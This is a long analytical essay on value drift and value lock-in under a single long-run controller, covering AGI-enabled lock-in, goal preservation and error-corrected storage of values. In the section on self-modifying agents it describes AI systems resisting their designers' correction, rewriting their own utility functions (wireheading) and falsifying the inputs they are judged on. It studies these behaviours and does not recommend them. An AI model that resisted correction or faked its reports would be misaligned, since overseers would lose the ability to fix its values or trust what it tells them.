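# Value drift and value lock-in under a single long-run controlling agent

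## The question of drift and lock-in under one controller

Value drift is a change in what an agent or institution pursues that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Value lock-in is close to the opposite. It is the point after which the values of all powerful actors are very unlikely to leave a much narrower range than was open before. Both could arise if a single agent, institution or tightly unified coalition controlled civilization for an extremely long time. Slow changes in its values would have time to add up, but it might also have the means to stop them. Stopping them would require giving something up, so the question is whether the controller would make that sacrifice, and how much risk of change it would accept to avoid it.

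These questions are about what it would be rational for the controller to do by its own standards, not whether anyone else should welcome the result. A tyrant and a wise parliament would face much the same problem of staying true to what they want.

### The controller and its values

A world under one controller is usually called a singleton, a term from Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The idea is much broader than world government. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. So could a population that had converged on the same basic values, since Bostrom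 is willing to call the shared values and the people who hold them an "agency". A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach. A controller is the agent, institution or unified coalition that holds lasting and uncontested power in a singleton.

Bostrom thought that Earth-originating life will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it block every internal challenge. This claim is about staying in power, and doesn't settle what the controller will use its power for. A controller could rule forever and still end up serving ends its founders would have hated, which is what "drift" means here.

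A change of values is endorsed, rather than drift, when the controller reaches it by a process it approves of, such as reflection or voting. Suppose a world republic extends legal rights to animals. The change is endorsed if the citizens argued about it for a century and then voted for it, but it is drift if the machines that count the votes had slowly become biased in favor of animal rights and altered the totals, even though the new law is word for word the same. Because the difference lies in how the change came about, a controller can want to prevent drift while still allowing endorsed change.

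### Two definitions of lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) is the main work on whether a controller could manage this. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if a very well-informed observer would be notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The report also uses the term for lock-in that ends before civilization does, provided that it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

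The probabilities in this definition are those of an imagined observer who has watched the histories of millions of civilizations like ours but still has to treat things like the weather as random. Giving an institution a 50 per cent chance of being very stable therefore means being unsure whether this observer would give it a high chance of lasting.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) instead defines lock-in as happening when key aspects of civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on ability. Applying it requires specifying who would make the changes and what options they have, which is difficult when the entities in charge were built to dislike certain changes. For example, it is unclear whether abandoning its constitution is impossible for a machine that has the physical means but will never want to. Forethought's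 *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) makes a stronger version of this objection. It argues that definitions based on inescapable states leave out rulers who could change their views and remake society but won't, even though these are among the central cases the word should cover. The essay calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best its writer knows of, but notes that there is no sharp line for how much uncertainty has to disappear.

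Finnveden and colleagues admit that the predictive definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly freezes one person's current best guess from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it will probably not change its mind. The difference matters a good deal for the controller's decision, because only the rash ruler has closed off endorsed change.

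### Why a single controller is a special case

Where many powers coexist, much of the change in values comes from competition between them. Bostrom notes that when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states overtake or invade it, its people emigrate, foreign technology arrives, and the example of more flourishing societies inspires reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. A singleton could even change which traits and values spread within its own population by deliberately altering what evolutionary pressure rewards.

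Several of the reasons Finnveden and colleagues give for why governments have failed to last depend on the existence of outsiders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom they cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Other causes are technological. Agriculture packed people together, which favoured hierarchy, and egalitarian values probably gave way as a result. Ageing and succession also matter, though it is unclear how much. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in office only four years longer.

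A controller with advanced technology could escape most of these pressures. It would have no foreign rivals unless it encountered aliens, and its officials might not age. Once civilization had invented every major technology, no new ones would disrupt it. Forethought compares the past to a spinning roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball settles. The analogy shows only that past upheaval need not continue, and it is not evidence that the upheaval will end.

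In a competitive world, a government may lose its values because a rival with different ones defeats it, whatever it would have preferred. A single controller has no such rival, so the remaining causes of drift are internal: errors in the stored record of its values, new experiences that shift the minds acting on those values, persuasive bad arguments, and subordinates with their own aims. The controller can take precautions against these or choose not to. If its values drift, it has either failed to prevent the change or judged that prevention would require too great a sacrifice.

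Having one controller also simplifies the question, because the definition of global value lock-in refers to all powerful actors and here there is only one. *What is Lock-In?*, a survey of definitions written for Formation Research, attributes to Jess Riedel a 2021 formulation in which the values of a singleton run by artificial general intelligence are locked in if they do not change over time.

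### Feasible, but at what price?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let a controller do without human officials. Assuming AI systems that can perform all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, Finnveden and colleagues argue that it will be possible to preserve detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing information. They also argue that, with enough investment, it will be feasible to build institutions of AI systems that pursue those values competently and faithfully until something external stops them or the values themselves imply stopping. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the power to defend itself, they argue, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

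All of this is about what is feasible. They only briefly discuss how likely anyone is to do it, and they say it may be that almost no humans would choose to build an institution whose goal they could not later change.

The steps of preserving the information and fending off disruption both seem solid to them, but they are less sure that AI systems will stay motivated by the intended values. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

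Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, since that is compatible with complete stagnation. Stability for billions or trillions of years is harder, because the institution would have to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, which requires technology beyond today's, and it might meet aliens or an unforeseen physical event. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They consider the arguments fairly robust support for the weaker claim that such stability should be given at least a 20 per cent probability of being feasible.

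Confidence that lock-in is feasible is greatest, then, for a controller prepared to give up growth, technology and perhaps philosophy. Wei Dai, commenting on the forum version of *AGI and Lock-In*, objected to its emphasis on feasibility. If the only workable method sacrificed 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, he argued, that would be more important to know than that the method works. He partly withdrew the objection because he had already been convinced that lock-in was feasible with extreme sacrifices, and other readers might not have been. The 99 per cent was a supposition, and the true loss could be far lower, but Dai was right that a controller would want to know how large it is. Finnveden and colleagues think that values might even stabilize without dedicated effort in a technologically mature world of immortal people and easily aligned AI.

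### The storage offer

The clearest statement of the controller's choice comes from another exchange in the same comments. The post appeared at the end of October 2022, and in early November Philip Trammell (username trammell), now a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a large file free of errors for a billion years. Lukas Finnveden, the lead author, replied on 5 December with a rough scheme that needed 25 times the space.

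Trammell replied the same day with two questions about that overhead. He first asked whether a civilization that gave 96 per cent of its storage to redundancy would lose ground to rivals. He then set rivals aside and suggested that even an early singleton might prefer to take on "a non-negligible risk of value drift later in time" if that let it have ten times the effective storage in the meantime. This storage offer is a good test case because the controller is safe from competition either way, and is choosing only between more storage now and more certainty later.

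Finnveden replied that evening. On competition, he doubted that the overhead need be large, since an institution might protect only a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, and copying those 25 times would take few resources. On the singleton, he argued that the controller will be "super rich regardless". If its values are satiable, meaning that resources beyond some finite amount add little or no value, it would happily devote a lot of resources to preventing really bad events of small probability. If its values are insatiable, so that more resources always mean more value, it would notice that most resources lie out in the cosmos and would be "obsessed with avoiding unwanted value drift".

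Both kinds of controller refuse the offer, for nearly opposite reasons. The satiable one has little use for ten times the storage, so it loses almost nothing by refusing. The insatiable one would like the storage very much, but the early benefits are trivial compared with what it would lose if someone with different values were in charge when the distant galaxies came into use.

Finnveden and colleagues make a similar argument in the report itself. They suggest that great wealth makes investing in stability more attractive for agents whose values have diminishing returns to resources. They also suggest that this investment is critical for agents whose values have no diminishing returns and don't discount the future. Finnveden returned to discounting in the forum reply, where he conceded that a controller might not think the investment worthwhile if its values include a pure time preference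 (counting later outcomes for less merely because they are later), or if it doesn't much care about the most probable types of drift.

Trammell gave a figure for the gain in storage, but neither man gave one for the "non-negligible" risk or for "the meantime", the period the gain would last. The answer to Trammell's question depends on both of these and on a few other quantities.

The risk is best expressed as a drift hazard, h, the chance per year that the controller's values drift given that they have not yet done so. Over these spans, even a small hazard can make drift likely. At a constant hazard of one in a million per year, the original values have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. An even chance of surviving a trillion years would require a hazard of about seven in ten trillion per year. The loss from a drift depends on the residual value, q, which is the share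 of value that remains afterwards, judged by the original values. If q is close to 1 for the likely kinds of drift, Finnveden's second exception applies and the controller need not worry much about drift. If q is zero, the drift destroys everything the controller cared about, and if q is negative, the successor does active harm.

The benefit of the extra storage depends partly on the resource elasticity, ε, which is the percentage gain in value from one per cent more resources. It is 1 for values proportional to resources and near 0 for satiated ones. The benefit also depends on the near-term share, φ, which is the fraction of the controller's total expected value, assuming it stays protected, that falls before the offer ends. In effect, Finnveden argues for refusal on the grounds that ε is tiny for satiable values and φ is tiny for insatiable ones. Pure time preference, at a yearly rate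 ρ, undermines the claim about φ by shifting weight towards the present.

The last quantity is protection effectiveness, k, which measures how strongly spending lowers the hazard. Spending an extra 1/k of all resources on protection divides the hazard by about 2.7. If k is high, the controller can make itself almost certain to avoid drift with a small fraction of its wealth, and Trammell's trade-off hardly arises. If k is low, even a very rich and very patient controller would have to decide how much drift to accept.

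## Which changes to its values a controller would resist

A controller that can stop its values from drifting still needs a reason to do so. The usual argument is that almost any goal gives it one, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. If this is right, a controller would resist drift whether it wanted to cure disease or glorify a dynasty, and an outsider could predict this without knowing its goal.

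### Why an agent guards its goals

Suppose a controller wants to preserve the world's books and foresees a change that would make it care about something else instead. It can only use its present values to decide whether to allow the change, so it considers what its altered self would do for books, not how pleased that self would be with its own achievements. A controller that had stopped caring about books would do less for them, so the present controller has a reason to prevent the change.

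Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), gave a more vivid case, in which an arsonist tampers with a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. Its future self would destroy the library, not just neglect it, so the agent has a strong reason to protect its utility function, the numerical ranking of outcomes that it acts on. Omohundro counted this among the "drives" of sufficiently advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. According to the summary in *Institutional AI* (2026), he expects it because agents are more likely to act in the future to achieve their present final goals if they still have those goals then.

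The book-lover protects its love of books for the sake of the books, and the argument doesn't require it to value that love for its own sake. It would give up the love if doing so helped books enough. If a donor credibly promised to build ten thousand libraries on condition that the agent lose all interest in reading, the agent should probably accept. The argument therefore applies only to changes that would set back the agent's present goals, which includes most changes of goal but not all.

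Which changes a controller would resist also depends on what it means for an action to serve a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and considers whether existing accounts can support it. For a controller that maximizes expected utility, a simple candidate is that one option serves a goal better than another if it leads to a higher probability-weighted score. This is also the version that has a formal result.

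### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument into a theorem and shows that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent studied. At every step, an agent in the model chooses both an action and the utility function that its next version will have. The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes the expected sum of these scores, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. The agent can make any rewrite at any time. This exaggeration of its powers is deliberate, because an agent that leaves its goals alone under those conditions would also do so with fewer opportunities.

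A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to install a function that always returns 1, the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a program meant to win at chess through a text interface, which discovers a bug that lets it reset its own utility function by typing a command. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99. A perfect score forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while honest play averaging 0.5 per step is worth 50. A hedonistic agent would rewrite its utility function to gain the extra 50, and would then have no reason to play good chess.

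A "realistic" agent foresees that rewriting its utility function would change how it plays, and it scores that future play with its current function. If the rewrite would make it play carelessly and earn only 0.01 per step by the current function, its total score would fall from 50 to 1, so it refuses.

An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts that future as though modifying itself would not change how it acts. Rewriting its goals therefore seems to it to make no difference, so it is indifferent between keeping them and scrambling them, and may well ruin itself by accident.

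The proof for the realistic agent proceeds one step at a time. If a possible successor would do worse by the original utility function than the original agent in some situation that might arise, choosing it has lower expected utility than carrying on unchanged, so an agent that chooses optimally won't choose it. Any successor it does choose must therefore also act optimally by the original function. The same reasoning applies to that successor's choice of its own successor, and to every later choice. Harmless rewrites remain possible, such as one that makes the agent compute faster without changing its behavior.

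Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they defined these agents as maximizing the original utility with full knowledge of what they will become. The theorem is useful mainly because it isolates the assumptions that the agent foresees how a change would affect its conduct and that it judges that conduct by its present goals. Real institutions often do neither. A government that grades itself against targets it can rewrite is a little like the hedonistic chess program. One that replaces its whole civil service without asking what the new officials will want is more like the ignorant agent. Even an extremely powerful controller can have either defect.

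The theorem covers only changes that an agent knowingly makes to itself, not accidents or tampering by others. It also does not rule out an agent corrupting the information its utility function takes in. The chess program could keep its goal but alter the chessboard software to report victories that never happened. Similarly, a controller could keep its constitution word for word while its ministries sent it false reports.

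It is also not always good for an agent to guard its goals successfully. A realistic agent with a slightly wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it, so a controller of this kind would protect its founders' mistakes as well as their ideals. Such an agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, since unfamiliar actions usually have lower expected utility by its current estimates.

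### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument is meant to apply to any final goal, however strange, so it can appeal only to means-rationality. But means-rationality requires an agent to take the means only to goals it has. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't violate this requirement, because it no longer has that goal.

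A critic on the forum LessWrong, where Southan posted the paper, simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she still has the goal, and stops on the second because she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic argues that she is not means-irrational at any moment.

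One common view of means-end rationality helps explain why someone might think that dropping an end doesn't violate it. On the "wide-scope" view, rationality forbids the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to avoid this combination: intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief. If dropping the end is a legitimate way to meet the requirement, it seems odd to call it a violation. The Encyclopedia adds, however, that the three options do not seem equally rational, and that critics object to the wide-scope view on this ground.

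Southan objects only to the claim that abandoning a goal is irrational. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent better at achieving it, and that keeping it is therefore usually instrumentally rational. He does not predict that an AI would abandon its goals, and he allows that an agent with well-being might have a separate, prudential reason to keep or drop them.

The obvious reply is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants a blue wall and knows that her choice will prevent it. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They answer that securing a means now is normally required, but not when the means is the goal itself, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal when it fails to achieve it. The critic responds that people are means-irrational when they don't take the necessary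 means, whether or not they achieve the goal, and Marian can see on the first day that keeping her goal is necessary.

The critic seems to have the stronger argument. The reason Southan and colleagues give would also excuse a novelist who is determined to finish her book but knowingly drinks a slow poison that will kill her first. She will never have failed at her goal while she still has it, yet drinking the poison is plainly irrational given that goal.

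Another weakness is the step from "irrational at no moment" to "not irrational". Writing before the timing paper, Chrisoula Andreou (2023) examines the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. If he is right, checking every moment of Marian's two days and finding none at which she was irrational would not show that she wasn't irrational over the two days.

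Much of the forum discussion was about what a goal is. One commenter, Petr, thought the objection described an agent that either considers only its next step or judges the future by goals other than its present ones. Another commenter wrote that the agent most people worry about maximizes the sum over time of V₀(s), where s is the state of the world and V₀ represents the agent's current values. Replacing V₀ with Vₜ, the values it will hold at each later time t, gives Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which adopts easy goals at the first opportunity. The second commenter knew of no satisfactory formal description of an agent that has goals but is indifferent to changes in them.

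Southan said that he was assuming neither kind of agent. He suggested that an agent could evaluate the future by its current goal but treat the goal's failure as irrelevant in any future where the agent no longer has that goal. The goal would then be conditional on the agent keeping it, as some human wants are. Someone who wants ice cream this evening does not usually mind if the craving passes before the shop opens. Seth Herd, another commenter, objected that a goal is hardly a goal at all if the agent has no desire behind it and no tendency to bring it about. Southan agreed that this was the part of the argument he most needed to develop.

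Whether or not the timing objection is right about rationality, it does identify a kind of controller that would not mind drifting. A controller that wants its monuments built only for as long as it wants monuments has no reason to protect that desire, but one that wants them to exist even if it stops wanting them does. Values that people would go to great lengths to entrench, such as the survival of a nation or an end to suffering, are nearly always of the second kind. The objection therefore weakens the claim that every possible controller would resist drift, but it gives little reason to think that a controller that cares about what happens to the world would be indifferent to it.

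### Changes a controller would welcome

Even a controller with ordinary, unconditional goals would accept some changes. The most important are endorsed changes, but a controller will welcome them only if its values have the right structure.

In the world republic described earlier, citizens may vote to give animals legal rights. Suppose first that its government aims only at human welfare until a vote replaces that aim. If the government behaves like a realistic agent and expects the vote to favor animal rights, it will judge the result by its present aim, conclude that humans would lose something, and try to cancel the vote. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem for machines that learn their values. If learning replaces the utility function, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that does not learn.

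If the machinery has a single lasting aim, to do whatever the citizens would choose after free debate, a vote shows what that aim requires and does not replace it. The republic can completely reverse its policy on animals without changing its deepest values, and it has good reason to protect the debate and the vote count from interference, including its own. Rulers who suspect they would know better after a thousand years of thought are in a similar position. They will want their later conclusions to prevail if the thinking is sound, but it may be very hard to tell sound thinking from a gradual corruption of judgment.

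A controller that defers to reflection or voting on how to treat animals still has something to protect. It guards the process that settles its views instead of the views it holds now. Changes to that process are still drift unless they are approved through the process itself.

Controllers whose values concern only their present selves would also have little to fear from change. An egoist who wants to enjoy the rest of his life is not in this group. He has good reason to avoid becoming an altruist, because the altruist would give away the pleasures he is looking forward to. Only an agent that cares about almost nothing beyond the present moment would lack such a reason. One of the LessWrong commenters pointed out that even an agent planning just two steps ahead has an incentive to keep its goal, since changing it at the first step could spoil the second. There are exceptions, such as a paperclip-maker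 that has run out of wire and so loses nothing by changing its goals. But an agent concerned only with the immediate present would be unlikely to win control of a civilization, and even less likely to keep it.

A ruler who cares only about his own lifetime is easier to imagine. He would guard his values while he lived and leave his successors' values to chance. His successors would then have to decide for themselves what to protect.

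An agent may also change its goals to influence how other agents act. For example, an AI system that expects people to blackmail it could alter its utility function so that giving in became intolerable, and make sure that potential blackmailers knew this. The change would serve its original goals, because nobody would bother to threaten it. This reason mostly disappears once a controller is in power, because it has no rivals to deter unless it meets aliens. But commitments it made while gaining power might remain. If a coalition won control by changing its members so that they truly wanted to honour a treaty, they would still want to honour it after every other signatory had become powerless, and they would regard losing that wish as drift.

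### How much of the original value survives

A controller has reason to resist a change to its values only in proportion to how much it would lose from the change. If the future is worth 1 to the controller without drift and q after a drift, the loss is 1 − q.

Suppose the republic's biased vote-counting machines give animals legal rights that its citizens would have refused after free debate. The rest of its constitution survives, and the republic still prevents wars, cures diseases and settles the stars. Its values have drifted only slightly, so by the original values the outcome might be nine-tenths as good as it would have been otherwise, which makes q 0.9 and the loss 0.1.

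Drift to indifference is more like the case of the hedonistic chess program. A controller that came to regard every situation as perfect would stop pursuing its old aims. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its delusion, and could be hard to stop. If it used the galaxies only for its own upkeep, q would be 0 and the loss would be 1, which is the whole remaining future.

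The value of q falls below zero for Omohundro's arsonist. Suppose a controller devoted to relieving suffering came to enjoy causing it, and pursued the new aim as competently as the old. If the result were as bad as the original future would have been good, q would be −1 and the loss would be 2. The original controller would prefer the end of civilization to this outcome. The loss is twenty times as great as the loss from drifting to a near neighbour, so even a remote chance of it may deserve some protection against it.

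A controller needs to know the average q over the kinds of drift that might really occur. Suppose that 90 per cent of drifts would lead to a near neighbour, 9 per cent to indifference and 1 per cent to something abhorrent. The average q is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.80, so an average drift loses a fifth of the remaining value. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that any drift happens, the expected loss is 0.2 per cent. These proportions are invented, but they show that Finnveden's exception for a controller that isn't much bothered by the likely kinds of drift requires near neighbours both to have a high q and to be very common among the possible drifts.

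A high q for a single drift may not be enough over a very long time, because small drifts can accumulate. If each drift preserved 90 per cent of what the founders valued in the previous controller, about 35 per cent would remain after ten drifts and less than 1 per cent after forty-four. Each controller might reasonably tolerate the next small change, although the founders would have been appalled by the eventual result. Real drifts need not compound so regularly, and some would cancel earlier ones. But a controller that tolerates a small drift should consider whether its successor will be any stricter about the next one.

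### Value fragility

The figure of 0.9 for a near neighbour may also be much too high. "Value fragility" is the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimizes very intensely will by default be worth little by the other's standards. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky originally made the claim about human values, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since framed it more generally. If the claim is true, a small drift can lose nearly as much value as a large one.

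This happens because two standards can lead to the same choices in ordinary cases and very different ones in extreme cases. Suppose a controller wants to maximize the total well-being of everyone who exists, and drift leaves it wanting to maximize the average. On present-day Earth, both versions would try to cure malaria and would vote the same way in almost any election. If it could fill a galaxy, the original might create 10¹⁵ people with a well-being of 1 each, for a total of 10¹⁵. Its successor might prefer a million people with a well-being of 1,000 each, for a total of 10⁹, so q is one in a million by the original standard.

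This applies to a single long-run controller about as strongly as it could to any agent. The controller has no rivals to hold it back, it may have mature technology and most of the reachable universe to rearrange, and its successor would inherit all of these advantages.

There are reasons to doubt that fragility is so general. The usual example is a machine that converts everything into paperclips, a goal so far from human values that it is weak evidence about small differences. A controller that aims to be helpful and honest, but has a slightly warped idea of honesty, might behave well in most situations for a very long time. It is unclear how much optimization it would take to turn that defect into a catastrophe. Nobody seems to have worked out in detail which differences in values would become catastrophic, and under how much optimization.

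The argument also assumes that a powerful controller will maximize some quantity, but many values don't require that. A constitution may consist largely of rights and prohibitions, which a ruler can respect without maximizing anything. A controller might also get almost everything it wants from a small part of its resources. A successor with many different aims might still satisfy most of the old ones, but it could also lack some that matter and sacrifice whatever it no longer cared about to get more of what it still valued.

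A drift in attitudes might not last. Fragility concerns the values that an agent ends up acting on, which may be the values it reaches after long reflection. If reflective agents reach the same conclusions from many different starting points, a controller whose attitudes had shifted slightly might still arrive at the values it would have reached without the shift. In that case q would be near 1 even if fragility were true. If reflection instead magnifies small differences, the two problems reinforce each other. Neither possibility follows from fragility, and a controller would need evidence about its own psychology to tell which applied to it.

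So a controller has good reason not to care much about likely drifts if its values are mostly rules, if they are easy to satisfy, or if it has strong grounds to think that reflection would correct small errors. A controller that wants as much as possible of one particular thing lacks these reasons. It would also need to be quite sure that fragility is false before relying on near neighbours. Suppose it gives even odds to a q of 0.9 and a q of 0.1 for them. With the same mix of drifts as before, the average q falls from 0.80 to 0.44, and a typical drift loses more than half of all future value.

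## Keeping the stored record of values free of errors

A controller that has decided which changes to resist needs a record of what it values now. The record could be a written constitution, but *AGI and Lock-In* suggests storing whole minds, because writing preserves too little of its author's judgment. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about dilemmas that later technology created, whereas a stored mind could study a new case and give a verdict. Either way, the record is a long string of bits held in physical devices, which decay. Of all the sources of drift, this is the one for which simple arithmetic can best estimate the resources needed for prevention.

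### Decay and repair

A stored bit is a physical state, such as an electric charge or the magnetic direction of a tiny patch of metal. A cosmic ray can flip it, and nothing about the flipped bit shows that it is wrong. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies of each bit, compare them regularly, and overwrite any copy that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, the record goes wrong only if two copies of the same bit flip between comparisons.

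Trammell's question was about a petabyte file (a million gigabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits), with less than a 1 per cent chance of any error over the billion years. Finnveden took an error rate for computer memory from an answer on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, which comes to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. He assumed that the computer repairs every group of copies once a day.

A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so a single unprotected bit would flip about 5.5 times on average. The chance that it never flips is e⁻⁵·⁵, or 0.4 per cent. By the end, each bit would be about as likely to be wrong as right, so the file would be noise.

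With three copies, the chance that two copies of a bit flip on the same day is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or 7 × 10⁻²². Over a billion years, this gives each bit about a 2.5 in ten billion chance of going wrong. A petabyte has so many bits that about two million of them would be wrong by then, compared with Finnveden's rough figure of a million. With five copies, three must flip on the same day to cause an error, which has a chance of about 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³. The whole petabyte then has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving the billion years without an error.

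The repairs matter as much as the copies. Finnveden admitted that the daily repair interval was somewhat arbitrary. With only yearly repairs to the same five copies, the petabyte would collect about 13 errors in a billion years, and without any repairs all five copies would decay into noise. But very frequent repairs could interfere with normal use, and mistakes made during them could outnumber the cosmic-ray errors.

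Voting among copies inside one computer cannot protect them if an earthquake destroys the computer. Finnveden therefore added a second layer of five sites around the Earth, each holding the full set of copies. He assumed that each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of being lost on any given day, or about one loss every three years, and that the others restore it within a day. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five sites on any given day is 10⁻¹⁵, which leaves a 99.96 per cent chance that this never happens in a billion years. Four sites would not be enough, because that chance would fall to 69 per cent. Keeping five copies at each of five sites accounts for the 25-fold overhead in the forum exchange.

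Finnveden thought his error rate was pessimistic, because working memory is probably more volatile than solid-state drives and nobody had optimized it for stability. *Keeping Bits Safe*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives some reason to think the rate is about right for whole storage systems. It describes a test at CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which a program wrote large files to the laboratory's data stores and checked them over six months. About 1.2 bytes in every billion became permanently corrupt. The article infers that a bit in these systems has a half-life, the time after which it has an even chance of having flipped, of at most 200 million years. Finnveden's rate implies about 130 million years. Most of CERN's stores were disk arrays with some built-in redundancy, so good disks alone don't guarantee a much lower rate.

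### From a billion years to a trillion

Trammell pointed out that a billion years is arguably only a small part of the possible future. Finnveden did not extend his calculation, but the same method gives these expected numbers of errors in the petabyte over longer periods:

| Copies of each bit | Errors in a billion years | Errors in a trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 million | 2 billion |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
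| 7 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

Five copies at each site would leave about a 9 per cent chance of at least one error in a trillion years, so the controller needs seven. Five sites would leave a 31 per cent chance of losing them all on the same day, and a sixth lowers this to 0.04 per cent. Making the record last a thousand times longer therefore takes 7 × 6 = 42 copies, which is only 1.7 times as much space.

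This works because each extra site multiplies the record's expected lifetime by a thousand, and each extra pair of copies multiplies it by about 20 billion. The redundancy needed in either layer therefore grows only with the logarithm of the time the record must last. Some growth is unavoidable, because a memory of fixed size can't protect even one bit from constant noise forever. *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications* (2021) derives an upper limit on how long the bit can survive, which grows exponentially with the size of the memory.

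Six sites on Earth would not last a trillion years, because the Sun will probably consume the planet in seven or eight billion. Sites around different stars could not restore each other within a day, because signals between them would take years. The simplest fix would be to put a full set of sites in each of several solar systems. That multiplies the total again, but more efficient storage would more than offset the increase.

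### Why 25-fold is an overestimate

The total is too high partly because the two layers correct some of the same errors. Even with one copy of each bit per site, the five sites could correct each other's flips by voting. But in a billion years there will probably be a day or two when only one site is working. If that site held a single copy of each bit, about 120,000 bits would flip that day with nothing to correct them. Three copies per site would be enough for those days, which cuts the total from 25 copies to 15.

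Replacing repetition with a better code saves even more space. *AGI and Lock-In* relies on Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem. The theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, including limits on how much errors depend on each other, someone sending or storing a long enough message can make the chance of error as small as they like while lengthening the message by only a fixed factor. An efficient code needs fewer extra bits than repetition because it shares them across a whole block instead of protecting each bit separately.

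In the forum's petabyte, about 120,000 bits flip each day, and identifying each one takes about 37 bits of information. Repairing a day's damage therefore requires at least about 560 kilobytes of extra information, which is less than a billionth of the file. No practical code would get close to this theoretical minimum for a petabyte-sized block, but real codes are still far more efficient than repetition.

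Large storage systems use erasure codes, which add a few "parity" blocks to a group of data blocks so that the system can rebuild lost blocks from the remaining ones. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *New Wide Locally Recoverable Codes with Unified Locality* that the storage company VAST stores 150 blocks of data in 154 blocks, and that Google has tested storing 96 in 105. These systems take up about 1.03 and 1.09 times the space of the data alone, compared with 1.5 times for a traditional system that stores six blocks in nine. The ten examples in *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2023) range from 1.18 to 1.5 times.

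Nobody designed these systems to last a billion years, so we can't infer from their overheads how much extra storage a controller would need. But we can make a rough calculation from the forum's assumptions. Suppose each site adds nine check bytes to every 96 bytes of data, the same proportion as in Google's code, and uses a standard Reed-Solomon code that can correct any four damaged bytes among the 105. With daily repair, the chance of an uncorrectable error anywhere in the petabyte over a billion years is about one in 10¹⁷. Each site then needs 1.09 petabytes instead of five, and five sites need about 5.5.

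The sites don't each have to hold the whole record either. The controller could divide it among eleven sites, each storing a sixth as much data as the original, so that any six could rebuild it. Data would be lost only if six sites failed on the same day, and the record would have a 99.98 per cent chance of avoiding this for a billion years. Including check bytes, the eleven sites would store almost exactly twice as much data as the original. A twelfth site would extend the protection to a trillion years and raise the total to 2.2 times the original.

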